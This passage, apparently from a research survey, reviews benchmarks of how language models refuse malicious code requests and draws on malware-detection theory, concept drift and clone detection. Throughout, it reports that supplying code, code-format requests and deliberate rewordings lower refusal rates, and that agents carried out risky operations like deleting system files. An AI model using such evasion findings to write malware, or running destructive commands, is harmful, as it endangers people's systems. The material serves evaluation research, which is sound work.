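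### Requests that are harmful on any reading

Many harmful code requests are unambiguous, although dual use makes some decisions difficult. A program that locks strangers' files and demands payment harms people who never agreed to it, whatever the user's job. Someone who wants to test a company's defenses against ransomware can use a harmless imitation. If a model understands a request for real ransomware, it should refuse it in any language or encoding.

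The Cybercrime Convention's drafters also thought that a program's design could settle many cases. According to the Council of Europe, they considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but decided that this would make offenses too difficult to prove. They also rejected covering every tool and relying only on the user's intent. As a compromise, the convention covers tools "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily for the purpose of committing an offence", such as virus programs. This usually excludes dual-use tools, and the convention separately exempts tools made for authorized testing. Even when a tool's design meets the definition, prosecutors must still prove intent.

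3R-Bench offers some support from real requests. All three experts agreed on the least restrictive safe response to each of the 150 questions, including the 50 high-risk ones. They had dropped any question they couldn't agree on, so their agreement shows that clear cases exist, but not how common they are.

It is reasonable to expect models to treat ambiguous requests consistently too. Whether or not a model should write a particular file-copying program, it has no better reason to refuse in Swahili than in English if both requests contain the same information. Uppaal and colleagues tested consistency within English by wording each dual-use request in five ways. On average, a model's answers were all safe for 53% of requests, all unsafe for 21% and mixed for 25%, though some of the mixed results may be due to chance.

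Dual use can't by itself explain why refusal rates fall in low-resource languages, because a faithful translation is as ambiguous as the original. It does explain how a model could treat every form of a request alike and still be wrong. If a request is openly harmful, a test that varies only its form can score the model's decisions for both correctness and consistency. When the right decision depends on facts outside the request, the test can fairly score only consistency.

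## What the malicious-code benchmarks show about code itself

Most multilingual refusal studies don't separate requests for code from other requests, but several research groups have built test sets of harmful code requests. These provide little evidence about how refusal differs between human languages, though some vary whether a request describes a program in words or supplies code.

### Describing a program and supplying one

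*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, on 473 malicious requests. In 282 "text-to-code" requests, the user describes a program and asks the model to write it. In the other 191 "code-to-code" requests, the user supplies malicious code and asks the model to fill in a missing part or translate it into another programming language. The models refused 40.36% of the text-to-code requests on average, but only 11.52% of the code-to-code requests. All 11 refused less often when the request included code. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so these rates are out of date, but the difference between the two kinds of request still needs explaining.

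Chen and colleagues suggest that models need more effort to understand code and therefore attend less to safety. They also point out that the usual safety datasets are almost entirely ordinary language, with hardly any malicious code. This second explanation is the wording view applied to code.

But the two groups also differ in how much the model contributes. In most of the completion tasks, the missing part averaged only 3.8 lines, so the user already had nearly all of the program. In the other group, the model had to write a whole program from a description. The automatic judge counted any completion as compliance, even if the added lines were harmless by themselves. The two groups also weren't matched versions of the same programs.

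The paper also offers length as an explanation, since the code-to-code requests were often long. Chen and colleagues report that refusal rates fell as requests got longer. But the percentages they give for each task add up to 100 across the length bands, so they seem to be each band's share of the task's refusals, not refusal rates. About two thirds of the refusals in the completion task came from requests under 500 tokens, which could just mean that most of the requests were short.

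The text-to-code results seem to support the keyword account. The models refused 60.80% of the 80 requests that contained openly malicious words and 28.43% of the 102 that didn't. (The remaining 100 used published attack templates.) But Chen and colleagues used a list of 83 words to sort different requests, much as Campbell and colleagues sorted the students' conversations, so the two groups also differ in the programs requested. Requests without such words may also be more ambiguous, so some of the gap could arise because the requested code has legitimate uses too.

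Refusal rates also differed across the nine programming languages used in the supplied code. Each language had its own set of programs, so the results can't show whether the language caused the difference.

### Writing code and running it

In *RedCode*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern when they asked agents to carry out risky operations on a computer. They wrote Python code for 25 scenarios, such as deleting an important system file, and translated most of it into Bash, a language for giving commands to an operating system. They then had GPT-4 restate each of the 1,350 pieces of code in plain text at two levels of detail, giving 4,050 tests in total. The agents worked in an isolated environment, where scripts checked whether they had refused the request, tried and failed, or carried it out.

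Agents rejected the operations less often when the request described them in plain text than when it gave the code. The published results by format cover only one agent, which used GPT-4. Guo and colleagues suggest that a description seems less dangerous because the agent must interpret it before anything can run.

The results from a second part of RedCode instead match those from RMCBench. Guo and colleagues gave nine models 160 requests for malware, written as unfinished code. Six models refused 40% or fewer, although Guo and colleagues note that models usually reject malware requests in ordinary language. Like Chen and colleagues, they say the likely reason is that safety training rarely covers requests in this format. But Claude Opus refused 98.9% of the requests, so a code format doesn't always prevent refusal.

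The results probably differ because code makes harm easier to see in some tasks than in others. In the tests of running code, a few lines specify the exact file and what will happen to it, and the agents most often rejected operations on files and the operating system. In RMCBench, the supplied programs could be thousands of tokens long, so the model had to work out what the whole program was for. Many of the text requests, by contrast, were explicit that the program was malicious.

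The tasks also require different decisions. An agent that runs a command may damage the computer it is working on, whereas a model that writes malware helps someone harm others later. Several of RedCode's scenarios involve ordinary programming mistakes, such as failing to handle an unexpected value, and it isn't clear that an agent should refuse to run code with such mistakes.

RedCode compares formats better because each description restates a particular piece of code. But the text version also requires the agent to write the code before running it. To separate the effect of format from the effect of task, researchers would need to test the same models on both writing and running the same programs, with each program given both as a description and as code.

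The matched design also allows a cleaner comparison of programming languages than RMCBench does. Rejection rates still differed between Python and Bash for the same scenarios, and Guo and colleagues think the agents' uneven familiarity with the two languages may be one reason. If so, refusal doesn't fully carry over between programming languages even for the same operation, though this evidence also comes from old models.

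### The same requests, reworded

MalwareBench compares direct requests for malicious code with reworded versions of the same requests. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) had experts write 320 requests, then produced 11 reworded versions of each. They tested 29 models with 350 million to 671 billion parameters. According to the paper's summary, the models refused 60.93% of the direct requests and 39.92% of the reworded ones.

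The size of that drop is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Elsewhere in the paper, the refusal rate falls from 70.56% to 51.50% for models built for code and from 51.19% to 41.47% for general models. No average of 51.50 and 41.47 can be as low as 39.92, so the two sets of figures must cover different answers or contain an error. If the two groups are weighted equally, the rate falls from about 61% to 46%, a drop of 14 points instead of 21. Both sets of figures show that models refuse less often after rewording.

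This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated requests. But the rewordings were deliberate attempts to get past refusal, so the results are more informative about evasion than about users who happen to write in another language or style. The averages also combine all 11 kinds of rewording, and MalwareBench has no harmless requests for comparison.

The choice of judge changed the measured refusal rate about as much as rewording the requests did. Li and colleagues used three models to judge the answers, and the average refusal rate was 45.05% with GPT-4o as judge, 63.20% with GPT-4o-mini and 40.68% with Llama 3.3. They also compared the judges with expert labels on 300 answers. The published error rates imply that GPT-4o misclassified roughly 10% of answers, Llama 3.3 13% and GPT-4o-mini 26%. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were non-refusals labelled as refusals, which fits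 the much higher refusal rate it produced. If the same judge scored both direct and reworded requests, its bias should distort the drop in refusal rate between them less than it distorts either rate.

Some of the "refusals" may reflect inability rather than a decision to refuse. CodeGen, the smallest model, had a refusal rate of 40%, 43% or 81%, depending on the judge, and its answers scored very low for quality. Li and colleagues mention "passive defense" in smaller models, which presumably means that they avoid causing harm because they can't do the task.

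This may also explain why the studies disagree about models built for code. In MalwareBench, these models refused direct requests more often than general models did. But in RMCBench, Llama 2 refused 48.84% of all requests, while the same-sized code model that Meta built from it refused 30.66%. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) tested 70 models on harmful programming requests and found that the code models didn't differ notably from the others. These results don't establish that specializing in code raises or lowers refusal.

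### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

A code request asks for working software, such as "Write a program that backs up my photos every night." A knowledge request asks for an explanation, such as "How does backup software decide which files to copy?" Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, argue that safety tests should separate the two, because a person can run harmful software immediately but would still have to turn an explanation into something that works.

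In their review of thirteen test sets, Young and Moody report that thirteen coding models refused nearly all harmful knowledge requests but refused matched code requests less often. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. If the result holds, models can refuse harmful questions yet write harmful code, even in English. General safety tests, which include many requests for text, would then overstate how often models refuse to write malware.

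The figures come from a companion study that Young and Moody described as unpublished in May 2026, and searches in December 2026 found no published version. So other researchers can't check its requests, models or scoring.

The comparison calls for caution because all 388 knowledge requests in the published prompt bank come from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that researchers have used since 2023. AdvBench covers fraud, weapons and disinformation as well as malware, so its knowledge requests may differ from the code requests in topic. Developers have also had years to train their models on AdvBench, which could help explain why models refuse nearly all of these requests. Taking the code requests from AdvBench too would make the two groups similarly familiar, but it wouldn't match their topics.

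A gap like this makes an overall refusal rate depend on the mix of requests. If *k* is the share of knowledge requests, *R*<sub>K</sub> the refusal rate for those and *R*<sub>C</sub> the rate for code requests, the overall rate is:

*R* = *k* × *R*<sub>K</sub> + (1 − *k*) × *R*<sub>C</sub>

Suppose that a model refuses 90% of knowledge requests and 40% of code requests. These invented rates give very different totals in two test sets:

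| Knowledge requests | Code requests | Calculation | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% | 50% |

The model behaves the same way in both cases. AdvBench is a real mixed set, in which 129 of the 520 requests are for code. This model would refuse about 78% of AdvBench requests, almost twice its refusal rate for code requests alone.

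The same arithmetic could produce a false difference between human languages. If an English test had the first mix and a Swahili test had the second, the refusal rate would be 30 points lower in Swahili even though language had no effect. Translating one fixed set of requests avoids this problem unless researchers later discard more of one kind of request than the other, for instance because technical requests are harder to translate.

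Young and Moody had five models label 3,133 requests from four test sets as code or knowledge requests, and took the majority label. After further filtering, 1,554 code requests and 388 knowledge requests remained. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), they extended the work to 6,675 requests from eight test sets, including 4,748 code requests and 1,923 knowledge requests.

More than 99% of the labeled requests from RMCBench, MalwareBench and RedCode are for code. Mixing in knowledge requests is therefore a smaller problem in the main malicious-code benchmarks than Young and Moody's general criticism suggests. It can't explain the low refusal rates in those studies, although the requests differ in many other ways.

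### Comparing and trusting refusal rates

Four models appear in both RMCBench and the malware-writing part of RedCode. The table shows how often they refused.

| Model | RMCBench, described in text | RMCBench, with code supplied | RedCode, malware in code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.9% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.4% | 2.1% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 55.7% | 12.6% | 61.9% |
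| CodeLlama (13 billion parameters) | 48.6% | 4.2% | 30.6% |

GPT-3.5 looks like the least cautious of the four in RMCBench and the most cautious in RedCode. The two teams may have used different versions of it, but they also used different requests and scored the answers differently. The same requests can also produce different refusal rates in another setup. When Guo and colleagues let the nine models test and revise their code as agents, all nine refused less often, and GPT-3.5's rate fell from 87.5% to 30.6%.

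Differences like these support the main conclusion of Young and Moody's review, that refusal rates from different test sets aren't directly comparable. The thirteen sets range in size from 100 to 12,662 requests, categorize malware differently, and contain different proportions of direct requests, disguised requests and tasks for agents.

The review also found that none of the thirteen reports Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels. This statistic measures how much several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

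*κ* = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose raters agree 98% of the time. If they use two labels equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.96. If they give 99% of the items the same label, chance agreement is 98.02%, and kappa falls to about −0.01.

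A low kappa can therefore hide good agreement. In *Code as a Weapon*, kappa was close to zero for four test sets made up almost entirely of code requests, although the judges agreed on 85% to 99% of the labels on average. Refusal labels would have the same problem for a model that refuses nearly everything or nearly nothing, so researchers should report percent agreement as well as kappa.

Judges labeling the prompt banks agreed with a kappa of 0.876 for the first version and 0.767 for the second. These values measure agreement on whether a request asks for code or knowledge, not whether judges can recognize a refusal. Qwen3-Coder-Next is listed on both panels of judges, although Young and Moody present the second as entirely new. The panels were therefore not fully independent, but they gave the same label to 94.45% of the requests they shared, which is still good evidence that the distinction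 is stable.

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with their own on 269 answers from RMCBench. The paper reports a weighted accuracy of 96.2%, but the two sets of labels matched on 237 answers, or 88%. Most mismatches were answers that GPT-4 counted as compliance and the researchers considered incomplete or irrelevant. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on whether an answer was a refusal in 264 of the 269 cases. The refusal rates based on its labels are therefore fairly reliable, but its count of harmful answers is too high. Li and colleagues' expert labels provide a similar check. Neither paper reports how well its human raters agreed with one another, which a kappa would measure.

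Al-Kaswan and colleagues, whose dataset isn't among the thirteen, show that people can agree closely. Three of the researchers independently labeled 1,000 answers to harmful programming requests, and each pair's agreement was between 0.91 and 0.95 on a related kappa for two raters. However, the team had removed vague and dual-use requests, so agreement might be lower where the right decision is least clear.

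Their labels also distinguish a bare refusal from a refusal with harmless information, an answer with a warning, and full compliance. Google's Gemma 2 models rarely gave bare refusals but usually declined with harmless information. Chen and colleagues would count those responses as refusals, but the same models would look much less safe in a study that counted only bare refusals.

Researchers still use the older benchmarks despite these problems. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) uses RMCBench and MalwareBench to test a new training method, and *SkillShield* (2026) uses RedCode to test a defense for coding agents on six models. Such tests can compare a model before and after a change. They are less useful for measuring how current models respond to unfamiliar requests, because the test requests have been public for a year or more and may be in the training data.

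### The comparison that is missing

To find out whether results from human languages also apply to programs, researchers would need to vary the human language of the request and the programming language of the requested code independently. A search found no such study, though it may have missed one. RedCode compares two programming languages but not human languages. Wahed and colleagues list MOCHA's restriction to English as a limitation.

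The missing study would test the same requests in every combination of human and programming language, pairing each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one. The table gives invented results for selectivity, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones.

| Language of the request | Code in a common programming language | Code in a rare programming language |
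|---|---|---|
| English | 85 | 75 |
| Low-resource human language | 65 | 30 |

In this example, the rare programming language lowers selectivity by 10 points when the request is in English, and the low-resource human language lowers it by 20 points when the code is in a common language. If the two effects added up, selectivity with both changes would be 85 − 10 − 20 = 55. It is 30, so combining the changes lowers selectivity by another 25 points. Separate studies of human languages and programming languages would miss this extra loss.

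The researchers would also need to test harmless programming tasks in each combination, to check that the model can write working code there. People who read each human language would need to check a sample of the refusal labels.

Such a study could also test two of the four views. Asking for a different programming language hardly changes the request, so the resemblance account predicts little change in refusal. A large drop in refusal would suggest that it also depends on the code the model is about to write. If models recognize harm but fail to act on it, their harmfulness scores should still separate harmful from harmless requests in the combinations where refusal fails.

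## Recognizing malware in new forms

Security researchers have studied how to recognize the same malware in new forms since the 1980s, long before anyone trained a language model to refuse harmful requests. A malware detector is a program that examines other programs and flags the malicious ones. People who write malware respond with malware variants, which are changed versions that keep the original's behavior, so a useful detector must recognize malware despite some changes. Researchers have worked out which changes each kind of detector can handle and why no detector can handle all of them.

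### Signatures and templates

The traditional way to detect malware is to search files for signatures, which are byte sequences that occur in known malware. A signature still matches if the rest of the file changes, for instance because the same malicious code is now in a different program. It stops matching if the bytes in the signature change, even when the program behaves the same. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, imagined a virus that a detector could recognize by the number in its first line. Changing the number would defeat that detector.

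*A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2007) defines two properties that describe how well a detector handles a given kind of change to a program. Let *M* be a known malicious program and *O* a kind of change, such as renaming variables, so that *O*(*M*) is the changed version.

- A detector is complete for *O* if it flags every program that contains *O*(*M*), which means it misses none.
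- A detector is sound for *O* if it flags a program only when the program contains *O*(*M*), which means it raises no false alarms.

In the journal version of the paper, Dalla Preda (2008) concludes that signature matching is generally sound but not complete. A model that complies with reworded harmful requests is roughly like an incomplete detector, and one that over-refuses is roughly like an unsound detector. Completeness is of little use by itself, since a detector that flags every program is also complete.

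In 2005, Christodorescu and colleagues proposed a detector that uses behavior templates instead of byte sequences. A template is a short abstract program with placeholders for the variables. The detector looks for steps in a program that match the steps in the template and checks that values pass between them in the same way. As a harmless example, the template "read a price, add it to a total, repeat" would match a program that adds up a shopping bill, whatever its variables are named and even if it does unrelated things between the steps.

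Dalla Preda and colleagues proved that this detector is complete for three kinds of change: storing the steps in a different order but running them in the original order, inserting steps that have no effect, and renaming variables. It is not complete for replacing a command with an equivalent one. The detector matches steps by their main operation, so a template that doubles a number by multiplying it by two wouldn't match a program that adds the number to itself.

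Their proofs describe a program by its trace, the sequence of values in memory as it runs. They call a change conservative if the original sequence survives, in order, within the new one. Suppose the total in the shopping program goes 0, 3, 8. If someone adds pointless steps, it might go 0, 5, 0, 3, 8. The original sequence is still there, so a detector that compares traces can find it. Any combination of conservative changes is also conservative, so researchers don't have to test every combination separately, but nobody has shown anything like this for refusal.

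Renaming variables is not conservative, because the names are part of the trace. The solution is to give the variables standard names, in the order the program first uses them, before the comparison. Reasoning models may do something similar when they restate an encoded request in plain English before deciding whether to refuse it.

The proofs behind these guarantees assume that the detector's two helper programs are perfect, which real ones are not. One helper reconstructs the order of a program's steps from the file, and the other recognizes when a group of steps has no net effect.

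### Watching a program run

Another approach is to run a suspicious program in an isolated environment and watch what it does. Nearly all changes to how the code looks leave this behavior the same. Even if most of the code is encrypted, the program has to decrypt it before running it.

Observing a program doesn't reveal harmful behavior that occurs only when no one is watching. Malware can wait for a particular date or input before it acts. In their review of the theory, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list detecting such triggered behavior among the problems that no procedure can solve in every case.

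A detector also needs a rule for which behavior is malicious. Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs with a copy of itself, possibly in a changed form. By that definition, a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) that compiles a new version of itself is a virus. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) gives the example of a program that replaces advertisements in web pages, which could be malware or an ad blocker that the computer's owner installed. This is the dual-use problem again, and observing the program's behavior more closely doesn't solve it.

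### Why perfect detection is impossible

Cohen proved that virus detection is undecidable, meaning that no detector can correctly classify every program. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of the verdict, spreading if the verdict is "not a virus" and doing nothing if it is "virus". Either verdict would be wrong, so a perfect detector can't exist. Cohen used a similar argument to show that no procedure can always determine whether two versions of a virus are equivalent.

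Evans reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Evans takes any program, prevents it from changing other files, and adds a virus that starts when the program finishes. The result acts as a virus only if the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in the 1930s.

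Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends the result from viruses to any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as whether a program ever prints the word "hello". No procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether the code contains the word "print". Signature matching avoids undecidability because it checks only the text.

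A detector could still be right nearly all the time, because the proofs show only that every detector must fail on some programs, and those might be rare or contrived. Cohen pointed out that a detector can be built to catch any particular virus, although a virus can also be built to evade any particular detector. Developers can choose which errors to risk, for example by accepting more false alarms to miss less malware.

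They can also avoid predicting what a program will do. Evans argues that a detector that watches a program and interrupts forbidden actions as they occur could in theory be perfect, provided someone can define those actions precisely without also blocking useful ones. Another option is to let a program change only temporary copies of files, which limits the damage whether or not the program is malicious. OpenAI's safe-completion training similarly limits what an answer contains instead of relying on a judgment about the user.

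### Detectors that learn from examples

A learned classifier infers its rules from programs that people or other tools have labeled malicious or harmless. It reduces each program to features, such as which system functions it calls. Changes to a program that don't alter these features don't affect the classification, and the classifier can handle other changes if the training examples varied in the same way. It can fail when new malware has features unlike those in training. Malware and ordinary software both change over time, so a classifier's accuracy tends to fall after training, a problem known as concept drift.

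By the late 2010s, published scores for classifiers of Android malware had reached 0.99 out of 1. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that much of this success came from the way researchers divided their data. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and retested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They scored them with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall *R* (the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags):

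*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

| Training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random division, with all periods mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row matches how people use a detector, since no one can train on malware that doesn't exist yet. The random split gives higher scores because malware comes in families of closely related programs. If a family has members in both the training and the test data, the classifier only has to recognize a relative of a program it was trained on.

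In the third row, a classifier can score well by telling old apps from new ones, without learning much about what makes an app malicious. The same problem could affect the studies of harmfulness directions that took harmful and harmless requests from different datasets.

The share of malware in the test set also affects the score. MaMaDroid's highest published score came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even though the training apps predated the test apps. But a classifier that flags every app would score 0.95 on that test, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1. At a realistic 10% malware, the same classifier would score 0.18.

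To compare how well classifiers last, the team averaged F1 over the two years after training. If *f*<sub>k</sub> is the score in month *k* and there are *N* months, the "area under time" is:

AUT = (1 / (*N* − 1)) × Σ (*f*<sub>k</sub> + *f*<sub>k+1</sub>) / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

The measure averages each pair of consecutive monthly scores, then averages the results, so hypothetical scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would give (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. A deep-learning classifier scored highest on this measure, at 0.64, although DREBIN did better for the first few months. MaMaDroid scored lowest, even though it had the highest score of the three in the original papers.

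The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) warns that a single cutoff date can make a classifier look good by luck and recommends repeating the test with several cutoffs. It also notes that the 10% estimate for malware may be out of date.

Some researchers try to detect drift before it causes many errors. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) trained classifiers on successive periods of a recent malware dataset and measured how much the classifiers' rules changed (*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*). Larger changes went with lower accuracy for every pair of malware families in only one of the set-ups they tried, so rule changes aren't yet a dependable warning. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE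 Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes another response, which is to withhold verdicts when the classifier's confidence is low. A language model could likewise ask a question when it is unsure, instead of refusing or complying.

### Language models that read obfuscated code

Language models can explain a program in words, which might help them recognize what it does after its surface features have changed. But they can also rely on those features, such as a function's name. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives a harmless example in which a model was asked to trace a short program that computes a binomial coefficient (the number of ways to choose some items from a larger group). The model recognized the function's name and calculated the answer from the standard formula instead of following the code. The answer was correct, but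 it would have been the same if the code had contained a mistake.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, tested how much names matter. They gave seven small open models 20 short programs in five versions and asked what each program would output. In an earlier study, 50 computer science students had done the same tasks. The table shows the share of correct answers for the students and the two best models.

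| Version of the program | DeepSeek-R1 distilled (7 billion parameters) | SmolLM3 (3 billion) | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8% | 45.0% | 40.5% |
| Meaningless names | 64.2% | 44.0% | 38.7% |
| Misleading names | 51.8% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| Rearranged control flow | 57.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% |
| Meaningless names and rearranged control flow | 56.2% | 33.0% | 31.1% |

Making the names meaningless hardly affected the two models' scores. Misleading names lowered the models' scores by 11 to 12 points, but the students' by only about 2. The models could apparently follow the code without helpful names, yet relied on the names when the two conflicted. This resembles the keyword account of refusal.

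Both of these models write out their reasoning. Most of the other five gave so few correct answers on the original programs that the changes could hardly lower their scores. Some of the prompts also deliberately limited or distracted the models, so the results are weak evidence of what they could do at their best. Results were also mixed in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026), which reports that performance usually falls as obfuscation becomes more complex, but that some changes improve it and general models can hold up better than models built for code.

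Stronger models do much better on programs that lack helpful names. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on two small compiled programs, which computers can run but people find hard to read. Neither was malware. On a seven-point scale of understanding, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the best human analysts on both programs. Size could still be an obstacle. In a set of 4,000 real programs, between 1.9% and 39.1% of those in each group were too long to fit in even a million-token context window.

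Heavy obfuscation can still defeat a strong model. In April 2026, Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could recover the password from differently obfuscated versions of a harmless puzzle program. The model solved 8 of the 20 versions that could be scored and none of the seven with the heaviest obfuscation. Recovering an exact password is harder than recognizing what a program is for, so these failures don't show that the model would mistake malware for something harmless.

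Microsoft has tested Project Ire, an agent built on language models, on actual malware. The agent examines a file with the same tools as a human analyst, including isolated environments for running it, and records the evidence for each claim in its report. Microsoft Research's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83 on a public set of Windows drivers, with false alarms for 2% of the harmless files.

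A harder test used about 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems could not classify. ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent* reports that none of them were in the training data. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), precision was still 0.89 but recall fell to 0.26, so the agent missed about three quarters of the malware. It raised false alarms for 4% of the harmless files. These rates imply that slightly more than half of the files were malicious. If only 10% had been, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of about 0.42, meaning most of the flagged files would have been harmless.

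Companies often obfuscate their software to protect it from copying, so obfuscation alone is not a sign of malice. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) studies whether language models can detect obfuscation in Android apps. Even if they can, a detector that treated obfuscation as proof of malware would flag many legitimate apps, just as a model that refused every encoded request would refuse many harmless ones.

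### How far the comparison with refusal goes

Unlike a malware detector, which examines a finished program, a model usually has to decide whether to refuse before any program exists. This is easier in one respect, because the request often states what the program should do and the model doesn't have to work it out from code. Cohen's argument and Rice's theorem concern the behavior of arbitrary programs, so they don't imply that a model must fail to recognize a plain request for ransomware in Swahili. They matter more when the user supplies code to complete or translate, as in part of RMCBench, or when an outside filter checks the code a model has written.

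In other respects the model's task is harder than a malware detector's. Equivalence between requests can't be defined as exactly as equivalence between programs. Dalla Preda and colleagues proved a detector complete for renamed variables, but researchers can't prove that a model's refusal is complete for translation. They can only test it on samples. A request may also be too vague to determine what the program will do, and nobody can run it in an isolated environment to find out.

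Malware developers change their code partly to avoid detection, whereas someone may write a request in Yoruba because they speak Yoruba. Later malware can also do new things, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.58 reflects both new behavior and new forms of old behavior. It can't be used to predict how much refusal will weaken in another language.

The lessons about testing carry over better. One is that the share of refusals that are correct depends on how many of the requests are harmful. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the others. It correctly refuses 95 requests and wrongly refuses 1,998, so fewer than 5% of its refusals are correct. With the same refusal rates on a test set split equally between harmful and harmless requests, about 98% would be correct.

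The most important lesson is to test on families and periods absent from training. For refusal, a family could be one harmful request together with all its translations and rewordings. If researchers divide these versions at random, the English version may end up in the training data and the Hindi version in the test data. A good result would then show that the model recognizes a familiar request in Hindi, but not that it can recognize a new one. Keeping each family entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data prevents this.

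Dates matter because developers may have trained current models on public test sets such as RMCBench and RedCode. Evaluators could avoid this problem by using requests written after a model's training ended, but only if test sets record when each request was written. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, makes the same point about malware data, since no evaluation method can restore dates that a dataset lacks.

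Wahed and colleagues withheld a category of malware from training, and Krasnodębska and colleagues withheld languages. A stricter test would withhold both at once and use only new requests.

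## Recognizing programs that do the same thing

Programmers often copy code and adapt it, so a mistake in one place may be repeated in others. Software engineers call these copies code clones and have built tools to find them. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Microsoft in which developers found code that could corrupt memory, searched for clones of it, and found three more pieces with a similar problem. A malware variant is also a clone of the original, but most clone research uses ordinary software, so it can test whether a detector or model recognizes the same behavior in a new form without also testing whether it recognizes that behavior as harmful.

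### Four types of clone

This Python function adds up a list of numbers:

```python
def total(numbers):
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        result = result + n
    return result
```

Researchers usually sort clones into four types. The table follows the definitions in Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*.

| Type | What differs | Example |
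|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only spacing, layout and comments | The function has extra blank lines and a comment |
| 2 | Also names and fixed values | `numbers` becomes `prices`, and `result` becomes `bill` |
| 3 | Also some statements, which someone has added, changed or removed | A new line prints the running total |
| 4 | Most of the text, although the code does the same thing | The function uses a different algorithm |

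A Type 4 clone could add the first number to the total of all the others, which it finds by calling itself:

```python
def total(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    return numbers[0] + total(numbers[1:])
```

The first three types describe how similar the text is, which doesn't guarantee the same behavior. A copy of the original function that started from 100 instead of 0 would still be a Type 2 clone, but every total would be wrong. Type 4 is the only type defined by behavior, and even there "the same" is loosely defined. By default, Python stops a function that calls itself more than about a thousand times, so the second version fails on long lists. The two functions are therefore not strictly equivalent, though most programmers would say that both add up a list.

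Translating the function into Java would keep its steps but change nearly every line, since Java needs types, braces and semicolons. Such cross-language clones fit the four types poorly because they can follow the same algorithm, like Type 1 clones, but share as little text as Type 4 clones.

### The rise and fall of a benchmark

For years, researchers tested learned clone detectors on BigCloneBench, a collection of Java methods (functions) that perform 43 common tasks, such as copying a file. It contains about 8.6 million pairs of methods labeled as clones and 279,000 labeled as non-clones. Kitsios and colleagues list nine detectors with F1 scores from 82.0% to 97.8%. Researchers had split the pairs at random for all nine, so the same tasks appeared in both training and testing. *TESSERACT* criticized random splits that similarly put related malware in both sets.

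In *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT*, Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues (2022) removed this overlap by training CodeBERT, an early language model for code, on the usual part of BigCloneBench and testing it on other parts.

| Test pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test set | 93.0% | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| New methods, some performing familiar tasks | 98.2% | 52.4% | 68.3% |
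| New tasks | 97.8% | 32.7% | 49.0% |

CodeBERT may have done little better than chance on the new tasks, despite its high precision. About 97% of all labeled pairs in BigCloneBench are clones. If the new tasks have a similar mix, a detector that flagged a third of the pairs at random would also have a precision of about 97% and an F1 of about 49%.

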